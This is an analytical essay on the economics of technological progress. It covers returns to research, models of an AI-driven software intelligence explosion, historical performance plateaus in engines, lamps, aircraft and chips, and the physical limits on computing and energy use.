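Suppose researchers try a million techniques instead of a thousand. If quality is spread evenly between zero and one, the best technique improves on average from 0.999 to 0.999999, because the first thousand attempts already came close to the maximum. If quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one, it has no maximum, and the best technique improves on average from about 7.5 to about 14.4. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds only about 2.3, so research effort that grows exponentially improves the best technique only linearly.

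With a heavier tail, called a Pareto tail, very good techniques are less rare. If techniques that are twice as good are always eight times as rare, making a thousand times as many attempts makes the best technique ten times as good. Exponentially growing research then produces exponential growth, with a β of three, which is close to Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy. Kortum's model also implies that patents per researcher fall as research expands, because patents correspond to records. The rise in patents per researcher that Fort and colleagues found, which also shows up in citations and breakthrough patents, counts against the model.

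Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) starts from the observation that many new ideas combine two old ones. Ten ideas make 45 pairs. If every pair yielded a new idea, there would be 55 ideas, which make 1,485 pairs. Possible ideas soon outnumber those that anyone has the resources to develop, so growth is limited by these resources rather than by the supply of ideas.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, combines recombination and search. Twenty ingredients make about a million possible recipes, and forty make about a trillion. If the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. Technology therefore grows exponentially if the number of ingredients does, even though the distribution of quality has no Pareto tail. But people have to evaluate the recipes, and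 300 ingredients make more of them than there are atoms in the observable universe.

If there is a limit to how good any recipe can be, recombination doesn't remove it. Trying more recipes only means approaching the limit sooner. A single device such as an engine has a limit of this kind because it must obey physical laws, but an economy that keeps inventing new kinds of product may not.

### When AI supplies the research

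Until recently, increasing research effort meant hiring more people or better-paid people. If AI does the research, better technology can itself increase that effort. This has begun to happen. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI completed 1% of the company's R&D work by itself, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% in August.

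Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power C, then S = C·A, and the idea production function becomes

(dA/dt)/A = C^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with the level if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above one. If r is exactly one, growth is exponential. If r is below one, the growth rate falls, although the level keeps rising. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but growth also changes from slowing to accelerating when that quantity passes one.

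Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows because research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, and r is about 0.63. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Then r is about 1.7, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months if nothing intervened.

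For isolated rivals on the same curve, the leader's lead would therefore shrink if r were below one, even without a ceiling. If r were above one, the lead would widen until something slowed the leader down. Progress could still be fast with an r below one. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

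### Thorstad's argument and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad uses diminishing returns to argue against the "singularity hypothesis", which holds that AI will improve itself within months or years until it is many times more intelligent than any human. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper, he cites the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research as a sign that AI researchers, too, would run out of easy discoveries. He also argues that the slowest of the many components progress depends on could hold back the rest, that physical and financial constraints could tighten, and that better hardware doesn't make computers proportionally more intelligent. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022 without a matching rise in computers' intelligence.

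Thorstad also rejects two arguments for the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that the evidence supports this at some times, while the hypothesis needs it to hold throughout. Bostrom claimed that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of systems every 18 months, which would mean that smarter designers could speed up progress enormously. But design effort had been rising fast.

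Jaime Sevilla, replying to the summary, objected that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth despite strongly diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most economically useful work and that output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had offered diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as a decisive one, and that believers in the hypothesis had yet to produce arguments strong enough to outweigh those reasons. Harris added that even very fast economic growth wouldn't show that AI could overpower humanity.

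The chip figures support Thorstad's argument less than they seem to. Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, but progress slows under automation only if β is above λ. For chips, β is about 0.2, among the most favourable values measured. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and intelligence are stronger, because the simple equation leaves out bottlenecks and its A measures efficiency. Ord notes that models of this kind describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence itself. The feedback loop can still run on labour alone, since more AI researchers do more research even if they are no cleverer.

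In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They expect frictions to turn such growth into an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI research.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Before AI takes over the research, one can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed this and other methods and described how hard it is to choose good measures of research inputs and outputs. Eth and Davidson report early estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses training data, and 3.5 for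 programs that solve logic problems.

The image recognition data were compatible with both a slowdown and an explosion, because the range for r was 0.8 to 2.4. If r were 0.8 after full automation, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, and if it were 2.4, each would take a third less time.

Eth and Davidson estimated 1 to 4. They went above most of Epoch AI's figures because training methods combine with improvements made after training, and because efficiency measures don't capture the new abilities that software gives AI. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, but both adjustments are educated guesses.

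Chan and colleagues cite newer work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues still call the uncertainty substantial.

The estimates of r could be too high because researchers had more computing power each year while they made these gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that help more as training runs get larger. With fixed hardware, that source of progress would be much weaker. However, some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which would make r too low. Counting the researchers in one subfield is also unreliable,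 because ideas from the rest of AI spill over into it.

A high r wouldn't be enough if research needed ever more computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used two versions of a model to test whether AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power. Substitution looked easy in the version that ignored the growing size of frontier experiments. In the version that accounted for it, researchers and computing power were complements, so extra AI researchers would soon have had to wait for computing power. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear which version is more accurate, since small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones.

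*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds another bottleneck to the condition for acceleration. In the simple model, research capacity doubles whenever the technology does. Here its growth depends on whichever is slower, the growth of effective compute or the decline in the share of tasks that only humans can do. If the slower process lets research capacity grow only half as fast as the technology, λ/β has to exceed two, rather than one, for progress to accelerate.

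Training time could also slow the loop, because a new AI system can't start work until its training is finished, and the longest runs take three months or more. Ord shows that if the time between generations stays fixed, progress can't approach infinity at a finite date, however large each improvement is. Eth and Davidson expect the delay to postpone an explosion rather than prevent it, since companies could use some efficiency gains to shorten training. The value of r must also eventually fall to zero, at the limits of what software can do on fixed hardware, and progress would begin to slow once r dropped below one.

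## What performance records show: engines, lamps, aircraft and chips

The equations of research describe technology as a whole. Performance records for particular machines show some of what they leave out, such as what stopped progress and whether a different kind of machine restarted it. Heat engines, lamps, aircraft and computer chips all have long records, and progress in each slowed for a different reason.

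### Heat engines

A heat engine's efficiency is the share of its fuel's energy that it turns into useful work. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, which began pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712, was about 0.5% efficient. James Watt's engine, on sale from 1776, reached about 3% because it condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which avoided wasting fuel on reheating the cylinder at every stroke. The best pumping engines in Cornwall reached about 12% in the 1830s, and the best steam power stations about 40% around 1960. Today's best combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in a turbine and use its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine with steam, reach about 64%.

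In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that every heat engine has a maximum efficiency, which depends only on the temperatures it works between. In modern form, the limit is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

with both temperatures in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. Newcomen's steam was at about 100°C, so with surroundings at 20°C the limit was 21%, and the engine achieved about a fortieth of it. Gas enters the best modern turbines at roughly 1,600°C, which raises the limit to 84%, and the plants achieve about three-quarters of that. Efficiency has therefore risen 128-fold since 1712 partly because the ceiling itself rose fourfold, as better materials let engines run hotter. The other factor of 32 came from getting closer to the ceiling. Since no engine can exceed 100%, efficiency can rise by a factor of at most 1.6 from here.

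AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a survey of performance records, finds that the average efficiency of steam power plants stopped rising in 1960 and was still flat when the data ended in 1970. The plants were well short of their Carnot limit, but hotter steam required expensive alloys and caused breakdowns. Engineers designed Pennsylvania's Eddystone plant, which opened in 1960, for steam at 649°C, but its operators later lowered the temperature. Progress resumed with the gas turbine, which engineers had developed largely for jet aircraft.

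### Lamps

Engineers measure visible light in lumens, which give more weight to the colours the human eye sees best. A candle produces about 0.1 lumens for each watt of heat it releases. Thomas Edison's carbon-filament bulbs gave about 2.6 lumens per watt in the early 1880s and tungsten bulbs about 12 by 1930, but ordinary household bulbs still gave only about 14 in 1990. A filament glows because it is hot, and at any temperature it can survive, it gives off mostly invisible infrared. Even at tungsten's melting point of 3,422°C, a filament would produce only about 50 lumens per watt.

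Fluorescent tubes, on sale from 1938, got past that limit because they make light without a glowing filament, and they eventually reached about 100 lumens per watt. White light-emitting diodes (LEDs) came on the market in 1996 at about 5 lumens per watt, less than the bulbs they later replaced. The best LED lamps in shops now give more than 200, and a laboratory LED passed 300 in 2014.

LED efficiency also has a physical limit. The most any lamp can produce is 683 lumens per watt, and only with pure green light at the wavelength the eye is most sensitive to. White light must include red and blue, which the eye sees less well, so its maximum is between about 250 and 370 lumens per watt, depending on how natural colours must look. Light per watt has risen about 2,000-fold since the candle, but white lamps that already produce 200 lumens per watt can't double their efficiency again.

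The older lamps also improved more slowly. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) estimated the typical size of each improvement in outdoor lamps and the wait before it. Incandescent lamps typically improved by about 12% after a wait of nearly 20 years, while LEDs improved by about 40% after less than four.

### Aircraft

The first official airspeed record was 41 km/h, set in 1906. By 1939 a German Messerschmitt with a piston engine and propeller had reached 755 km/h. Propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound. In 2017 a modified piston-engined fighter reached 855 km/h, just 13% faster than the Messerschmitt. Jets took the record in the 1940s. They reached 976 km/h in 1945, 1,822 in 1956 and 3,530 in 1976, when the American SR-71 spy plane set a record that still stands.

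The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes this history as three or four generations of engine, each replaced when it reached its limits. It says the record stopped near 3,500 km/h because ramjets (jet engines that compress air by their own forward speed) could go no faster and because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The lack of will matters more, because physics allowed at least twice that speed. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown at 7,274 km/h in 1967, although the official record doesn't count it because a bomber carried it into the air. Satellites could photograph enemy territory without putting a pilot at risk, so air forces had little reason to pay for a faster spy plane.

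Airlines had even less reason to go faster. Drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, as Ayres (1987) points out in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*. The supersonic Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as slower airliners, and its service lost money despite premium fares and huge government subsidies for building the planes. From 1973 the United States also banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Airliners still cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958. But manufacturers kept improving fuel efficiency, which airlines would pay for. New airliners used about 40% less fuel per passenger-kilometre in 2019 than in 1970.

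### Chips

Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had a clock speed of 0.74 megahertz, or 740,000 cycles a second. By 2004, Intel's fastest chip ran at 3,800 megahertz, more than 5,000 times as fast. That year Intel cancelled a planned 4,000-megahertz version. Two decades later, its fastest desktop chip could briefly reach 6,200 megahertz, an average increase of about 2.5% a year since 2004.

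Heat caused the stall. A transistor that switches on and off uses power in proportion to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For decades, engineers could make transistors 30% smaller in each direction, lower C and V by 30% and raise f by about 40%. Each transistor then used half as much power and took up half as much space, so the chip ran faster without getting hotter. In the early 2000s, voltages stopped falling at around one volt, because at lower voltages transistors leak too much current when they are off. If V stays the same, shrinking the transistors and raising the clock speed as before doubles the heat from each square centimetre.

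Transistors kept shrinking, though maintaining the pace took steeply more research effort. Designers used the extra transistors to put many processors side by side on one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon, compared with 125 million on Intel's 2004 chip, although part of the increase comes from using much more silicon. Parallel processors can replace faster clocks as a source of speed only for work that can be split up. Graphics and AI training benefit enormously, but a program in which each step depends on the last gains little.

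| Record | Start | Latest or peak | Average growth | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat engine efficiency | 0.5% (1712) | 64% (2020s) | 1.6% a year | Near its limit |
| Lumens per watt | 0.1 (1800) | 200 (2020s) | 3.5% a year | Near its limit |
| Airspeed, km/h | 41 (1906) | 3,530 (1976) | 6.6% a year | No new record |
| Clock speed, megahertz | 0.74 (1971) | 3,800 (2004) | 30% a year | 2.5% a year |
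| Transistors per processor | 2,300 (1971) | 208 billion (2024) | 41% a year | Still rising |

Only engines and lamps are close to a physical limit on the quantity in the table. That limit applies to energy use, not cost, so light per dollar could double again if lamps and electricity got cheaper, even though light per watt can't.

### How S-curves add up

In the records for lamps and aircraft, the performance of each design rose and then flattened before another design replaced it. A chain of such S-curves can look like a single exponential over a long period. Suppose that each generation of a technology follows a logistic curve with an early growth rate of 50% a year, that each ceiling is ten times as high as the last, and that a new generation passes half its ceiling every 20 years. The best performance available then rises tenfold every 20 years, an average of 12% a year, but the growth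 is uneven. It only doubles in the decade after a generation passes half its ceiling, then grows fivefold in the next decade. Over the five years or so before each new generation takes the lead, it rises by less than 1% in total.

The leader's advantage over a rival grows and shrinks with each generation of technology. If the follower is always five years behind, the two are within 1% of each other just before a new generation arrives. The leader then gets that generation first and is soon almost six times ahead. Rivals who have drawn level on a plateau may therefore be equal only until someone finds the successor. If there is no successor, they stay level. For example, an air force that matched the SR-71 today would equal the record set in 1976.

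A firm that leads in an old technology may also switch to the new one too late. Sood and colleagues describe how Sony kept investing in cathode-ray screens after liquid-crystal displays first overtook them in resolution in 1996. Cathode-ray screens regained the lead for a few years, then lost it for good in 2001. Samsung, which had backed the newer technology, became the world's largest maker of liquid-crystal monitors, and Sony had to seek a joint venture with it.

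Ayres explains the pattern by barriers and breakthroughs. Early research after a breakthrough brings large gains, and returns then decline until inventors reach the next barrier. Barriers often come from the laws of nature. Smelting iron ore takes about 1,100°C, but turning large amounts of pig iron into steel takes more than 1,540°C. Raising a furnace's temperature from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was therefore worth little, while raising it from 1,500°C to 1,550°C made cheap steel possible in the 1850s. Another 50°C would have been worth much less once steelmakers had passed the barrier.

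In other cases, the missing piece belongs to a different technology. Watt could not have produced his engines commercially without John Wilkinson's 1774 machine for boring accurate cylinders. Inventors of cars and aeroplanes had to wait for a light enough engine. Ayres therefore argues that the chance of a major innovation depends heavily on the state of supporting technologies and doesn't simply rise with research spending. A leader who spends ten times as much as its rivals may get stuck at the same barrier and have to wait for someone else's breakthrough.

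Ayres's best figures on declining returns come from oil refining. The first process for "cracking" heavy oil into petrol, introduced in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. The three processes that followed, up to 1942, cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million to bring to market, and each improved performance by 22% to 35% over the one before. Performance didn't improve after 1942. These figures cover only one industry, and Ayres admits that others like them are scarce because companies seldom publish what they spend on research.

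### Exponentials in the larger datasets

Studies that compare dozens of technologies mostly find steady exponential improvement, with few signs of a plateau. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) examined 28 kinds of technology using 71 measures of performance. All 28 fitted an exponential trend well, improving at rates between 3.1% and 65% a year. The trend held even where the number of new patents was not growing exponentially, so it didn't seem to depend on inventions arriving ever faster.

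Magee and colleagues defined a technology by what it does and the body of knowledge it uses, then tracked the best performance of any design rather than following a single one. The resulting trend joins many short S-curves. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) acknowledge that short stretches of the trend can look like S-curves, but say the pattern doesn't persist over longer periods. They cite Clayton Christensen's finding that when a component's performance flattened, the plateau was specific to one firm, which means a company can reach a plateau that its rivals avoid.

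Singh and colleagues also estimated improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, which cover 97% of American patents. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% a year for a kind of network software. They inferred these rates from how central each technology's patents are in the citation network, after checking the method on about 30 technologies with measured performance. The calculation assumes exponential improvement, so it can't show whether any of the 1,757 has reached a plateau.

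Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, studied costs instead of performance. They had data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, for 10 to 39 years each. For each year in the data, they used only the figures up to that year to forecast later costs with six formulas, then measured the errors. Wright's law, which holds that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, was the most accurate. The generalised Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, was nearly as accurate.

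The two laws give nearly the same forecasts because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If costs fall as e^(−mt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then costs fall as cumulative production to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. The forecasts diverge once production stops growing. Suppose a factory has made ten years' worth of output and continues at the same annual rate. Its cumulative production takes ten years to double, 20 more to double again and another 40 to double a third time. Under Wright's law, its costs keep falling ever more slowly, without reaching a floor. Nagy and colleagues couldn't test this properly because production rarely fell much in their data. None of the six formulas they compared includes a cost floor, so they were comparing only different kinds of unlimited improvement.

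Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, allow for luck. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant, which is the trend, plus a random shock:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

The shocks accumulate, so if costs fall less than usual for a few years, the forecast continues at the old rate from the new level instead of returning to the old line. A run of bad luck can therefore look like the start of an S-curve's plateau. Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies and found that forecast errors grew with time about as fast as the model predicts.

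The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis disagree with the exponential account. In a 2005 study of 14 technologies in four markets, they found that performance didn't follow a single S-curve but stayed flat for long periods and then jumped. In later work with James and Zhu, they studied 25 technologies in six markets, including printers, computer memory and car batteries, and used earlier data to forecast each technology's last five years. A model of steps and waits had the lowest median error, at 0.20, compared with 0.24 for assuming no change, 0.27 for logistic curves and 0.45 for exponential curves.

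This result is weaker evidence against exponential trends than it seems. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on the market each year, so recorded performance stays flat until a better product appears. Many of the technologies typically went four years or more between improvements, so a forecast of no change over five years will often be nearly right, but over 50 years it would have been badly wrong. They also followed each type of lamp separately, while Magee's approach would measure the performance of lamps in general, which can keep rising even when incandescent lamps stop improving.

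### Performance and adoption are different curves

The best-known S-curve in the study of technology describes adoption. A few people buy a new product, others hear about it from them, and sales slow when almost everyone who wants one has it. Adoption can't exceed 100% of possible users, but that ceiling doesn't limit how good the product can become. Use can also keep growing when a measure of performance doesn't improve. The world's airlines carried about 14 times as many passengers in 2019 as in 1970, although airliners were no faster.

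Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, suspects that researchers have confused performance curves with adoption curves. Adoption depends on more than performance. *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes work by Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner that attributes differences in the speed of adoption partly to the other products and services a technology relies on. A logistic curve fitted to sales or patent counts, such as the curves for information technology in Asia and Europe, is therefore weak evidence about a ceiling on performance.

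The two curves are connected, however. If Wright's law is right, a technology improves fastest while production is growing, and improvement slows once most people own the product and only buy replacements. Performance would then level off, at least for a time, even though it was still far from a physical limit.

### Whether plateaus are chosen after the fact

The SR-71 may be famous because nothing faster followed it, so a list of well-known plateaus could exaggerate how often progress stops. AI Impacts provides something closer to a count of plateaus, based on 11 series that include tractors, bridges, particle accelerators and land speed records. The series contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus or marked slowdowns, averaging 21 years. In 14 of the 18 cases, progress had resumed by the time the series ended.

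If these figures are typical, plateaus are common but usually temporary. A follower less than 20 years behind would often have time to catch up during one, but could fall behind again when progress resumed. But the sample is small, and AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests. Several series come from its earlier research into sudden jumps in progress, and a technology that jumps is likely to be flat before or after. Artificial light intensity, for instance, rose by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years thanks to lasers, then didn't rise for 19 years. War also contributed, because several plateaus fall in the Second World War, when research priorities changed.

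The larger datasets are probably biased in the other direction, toward technologies that improve. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, petrol and combined-cycle gas plants, because their costs were not falling by a statistically significant amount. The price of coal, which they mention separately, has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and the cost of American nuclear power has roughly doubled or tripled. The remaining 53 technologies therefore can't show how often technologies fail to improve, though dropping the others makes sense in a study of improving technologies. Not all of the 13 are plateaus, since the series for gas plants covers only ten years and the price of petrol depends heavily on the price of oil.

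The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of technology. Magee prefers measures of output per unit of input that don't depend on natural resources, partly because they produce simpler patterns, and suggests that Gordon Moore was wise to track transistors per chip instead of a measure such as transistor speed. Clock speed would have shown one of the most abrupt plateaus in modern technology. Magee also calculates that a logistic curve fitted to Moore's own early data would have implied a ceiling below 10,000 transistors per chip, but the actual figure was around a billion by 2008.

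The barriers that Ayres believed were still standing in 1987 are a fairer test of his theory, because he couldn't know the outcome. He expected practical fusion power to be decades away, and there is still no commercial fusion plant. He also wrote that progress in computer chess had slowed, that machines were still significantly worse than the best players, and that nobody was still predicting when they would catch up. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, ten years later.

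## Physical and mathematical limits, and the distance left to them

Unlike the barrier in computer chess, which programmers eventually got past, limits that follow from the laws of physics or from a mathematical proof can't be overcome, and they are the same for every country and company. They set the latest date by which growth must slow. They also cap the size of a lead, because even a rival that never improves on today's technology can fall behind by no more than the distance between today's level and the limit.

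### The minimum energy of a calculation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release at least this much heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. The heat is unavoidable because a memory cell that could have held either a 0 or a 1 has only one possible state after erasure. By the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder can't fall, so the disorder lost from the memory must reappear in the surroundings as heat.

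Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. For example, adding two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit number erases eight bits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They put today's chips at about 10^13, which is about six and a half orders of magnitude lower.

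Colder chips wouldn't help on Earth, even though the minimum energy for erasing a bit falls with temperature. Each erasure at 3 kelvins takes a hundredth as much energy as at 300 kelvins, but by Carnot's rule, pumping that heat out into surroundings at 300 kelvins takes at least 99 times as much energy again, so the total is at least as much as for a chip running at 300 kelvins.

A reversible computer could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit allows, because the limit applies only to erasing information. The inputs to each step can always be worked out from the outputs, so the computer erases nothing. Davidson and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their estimates.

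### Limits of today's chips

Nearly all processors use a type of circuit called CMOS, which has a lower ceiling on energy efficiency. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that ceiling by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. A transistor operating at Landauer's minimum would be unreliable, so dependable switching takes roughly 10 to 350 times as much energy. A single 4-bit calculation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The energy needed to charge the wires is proportional to their length and to the square of the voltage.

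The wires are the tighter constraint. The charge that a centimetre of wire holds at a given voltage has hardly changed since 2007, and Ho and colleagues see little prospect of a large improvement without radically different materials. But cutting the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1, the lowest they consider practical, would by itself reduce the energy needed to charge the wires by a factor of 49.

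They estimate that CMOS chips can become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, give or take a factor of about five. The efficiency of graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI runs on, has doubled roughly every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years. CMOS chips would then still be short of Landauer's limit by a factor of about 10,000, and only a different kind of hardware could get closer to it.

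The CMOS limit would also affect the price of computing. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculate that running it for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity. If chips become much cheaper but stop becoming more energy-efficient, electricity will make up most of the cost, and the limit on affordable computing will be lower in countries where energy is expensive.

The speed of light limits how fast a computer can finish a calculation in which each step depends on the last. At the H100's clock speed, light travels 16 centimetres per cycle, so a signal needs at least 6,000 cycles to cross a data centre one kilometre long. Adding chips increases the total work done but doesn't shorten these delays. A ring of computers around the Sun at the Earth's distance would have enormous computing power, but a message from one side to the other would take nearly 17 minutes.

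### How long energy use can grow

Once chips stop becoming more efficient, computing can grow only by using more energy, and almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. In 2022 the world used energy at an average rate of about 20 trillion watts. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that this equals 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

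Balbi and Lingam use a simple formula for the warming that waste heat causes:

warming = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the Earth's average surface temperature, about 288 kelvins. Q is the waste heat per square metre, and F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs per square metre, about 238 watts. The formula predicts about a hundredth of a degree of warming from today's waste heat. This is probably an underestimate. For regions that give off 1.2 watts of waste heat per square metre, the formula predicts 0.36°C of warming, while detailed climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54°C.

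Under steady growth, the time left before any limit is

years = ln(limit/today's level)/ln(1 + growth rate)

where growth compounds once a year, so 100% means doubling every year.

| Limit on energy use | Multiple of today's use | Years at 2% | Years at 30% | Years at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 3°C | 250 | 280 | 21 | 8 |
| Solar power on Earth reaches its maximum | 3,000 | 400 | 31 | 12 |
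| Waste heat equals the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 6,000 | 440 | 33 | 13 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 1,540 | 117 | 44 |

The figure for solar power on Earth comes from Davidson and colleagues. At the third limit, the formula gives 55°C of warming and an average surface temperature of about 70°C. Balbi and Lingam conclude that even at 1% growth, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

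Solar panels heat the planet less than nuclear or fossil power, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have heated the Earth anyway. They add heat only because they are darker than what they cover. If panels reflect 10% of the light and the Earth as a whole reflects 30%, the extra heat is about 22% of the energy the panels absorb. But panels that absorbed 3,000 times as much energy as people use now would still warm the Earth by about 8°C, according to the same formula. Collectors and computers in space would avoid the problem, since they would radiate their heat away from the Earth.

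An economy can also grow faster than its energy use by becoming more efficient. If computing became six and a half orders of magnitude more efficient, it could grow at 2% a year for 760 years without using more energy. At 30% a year, the same improvement would last 57 years, and at 100% it would last 22.

Once energy use passes the Sun's output, the speed of light limits even slow growth. After another 1,280 years of growth at 2% a year, energy use would be 100 billion times the Sun's output, comparable to the output of all the stars in the Milky Way. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could reach most of those stars in time.

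### How far AI could advance

Davidson and colleagues use physical limits to estimate how much more AI can improve. They consider three sources of progress, which they measure in effective compute.

| Source of progress | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | About 13 |
| Chip technology | About 2 with CMOS, about 6 in total at Landauer's limit |
| Chip production | About 5 with energy captured on Earth, about 9 more with the whole Sun |

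The figure for chip production starts from an estimate that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. It assumes that this share could rise a hundredfold and the total energy supply 3,000-fold, so the energy available to AI chips could grow by a factor of 300,000. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply that by roughly another billion.

The software figure is based on a comparison with human learning. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Davidson and colleagues assumed that training GPT-6, which didn't exist yet, would take 10^29. If each operation is equally useful in both cases, AI would need to become 100,000 times as efficient, or five orders of magnitude, to match human learning. They then added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because human learning is itself far from perfect, and took the midpoint of the total range of 9 to 17.

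If all three sources reached their limits, effective compute could grow by about 24 orders of magnitude using energy from the Earth, or 33 using the whole Sun. Software and chip technology, which followers can copy, account for 19 of the 33. The other 14 come from having more chips and energy, which can stay unequal even between rivals with the same technology.

### A model of software approaching its ceiling

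Tom Davidson and his co-author Houlden put a software ceiling into a model of AI progress, described in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The model starts when AI can do all AI research, with each human researcher replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The amount of computing power stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from software. Three uncertain quantities drive the results:

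- The first is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over. The range is 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8.
- The second is r, the returns to research, adjusted for the shortage of computing power for experiments. It starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The third is the distance to the ceiling, which is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, with every value in between equally likely.

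The model proceeds one doubling of software at a time. Each doubling takes the previous doubling's time multiplied by

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p, usually about 0.3, reflects how poorly research divides among many workers. Software had recently been doubling every three months by the model's measure, so a speed-up of 8 cuts the first doubling to 11 days. If r is 1.2, the next takes about 3% less time than that.

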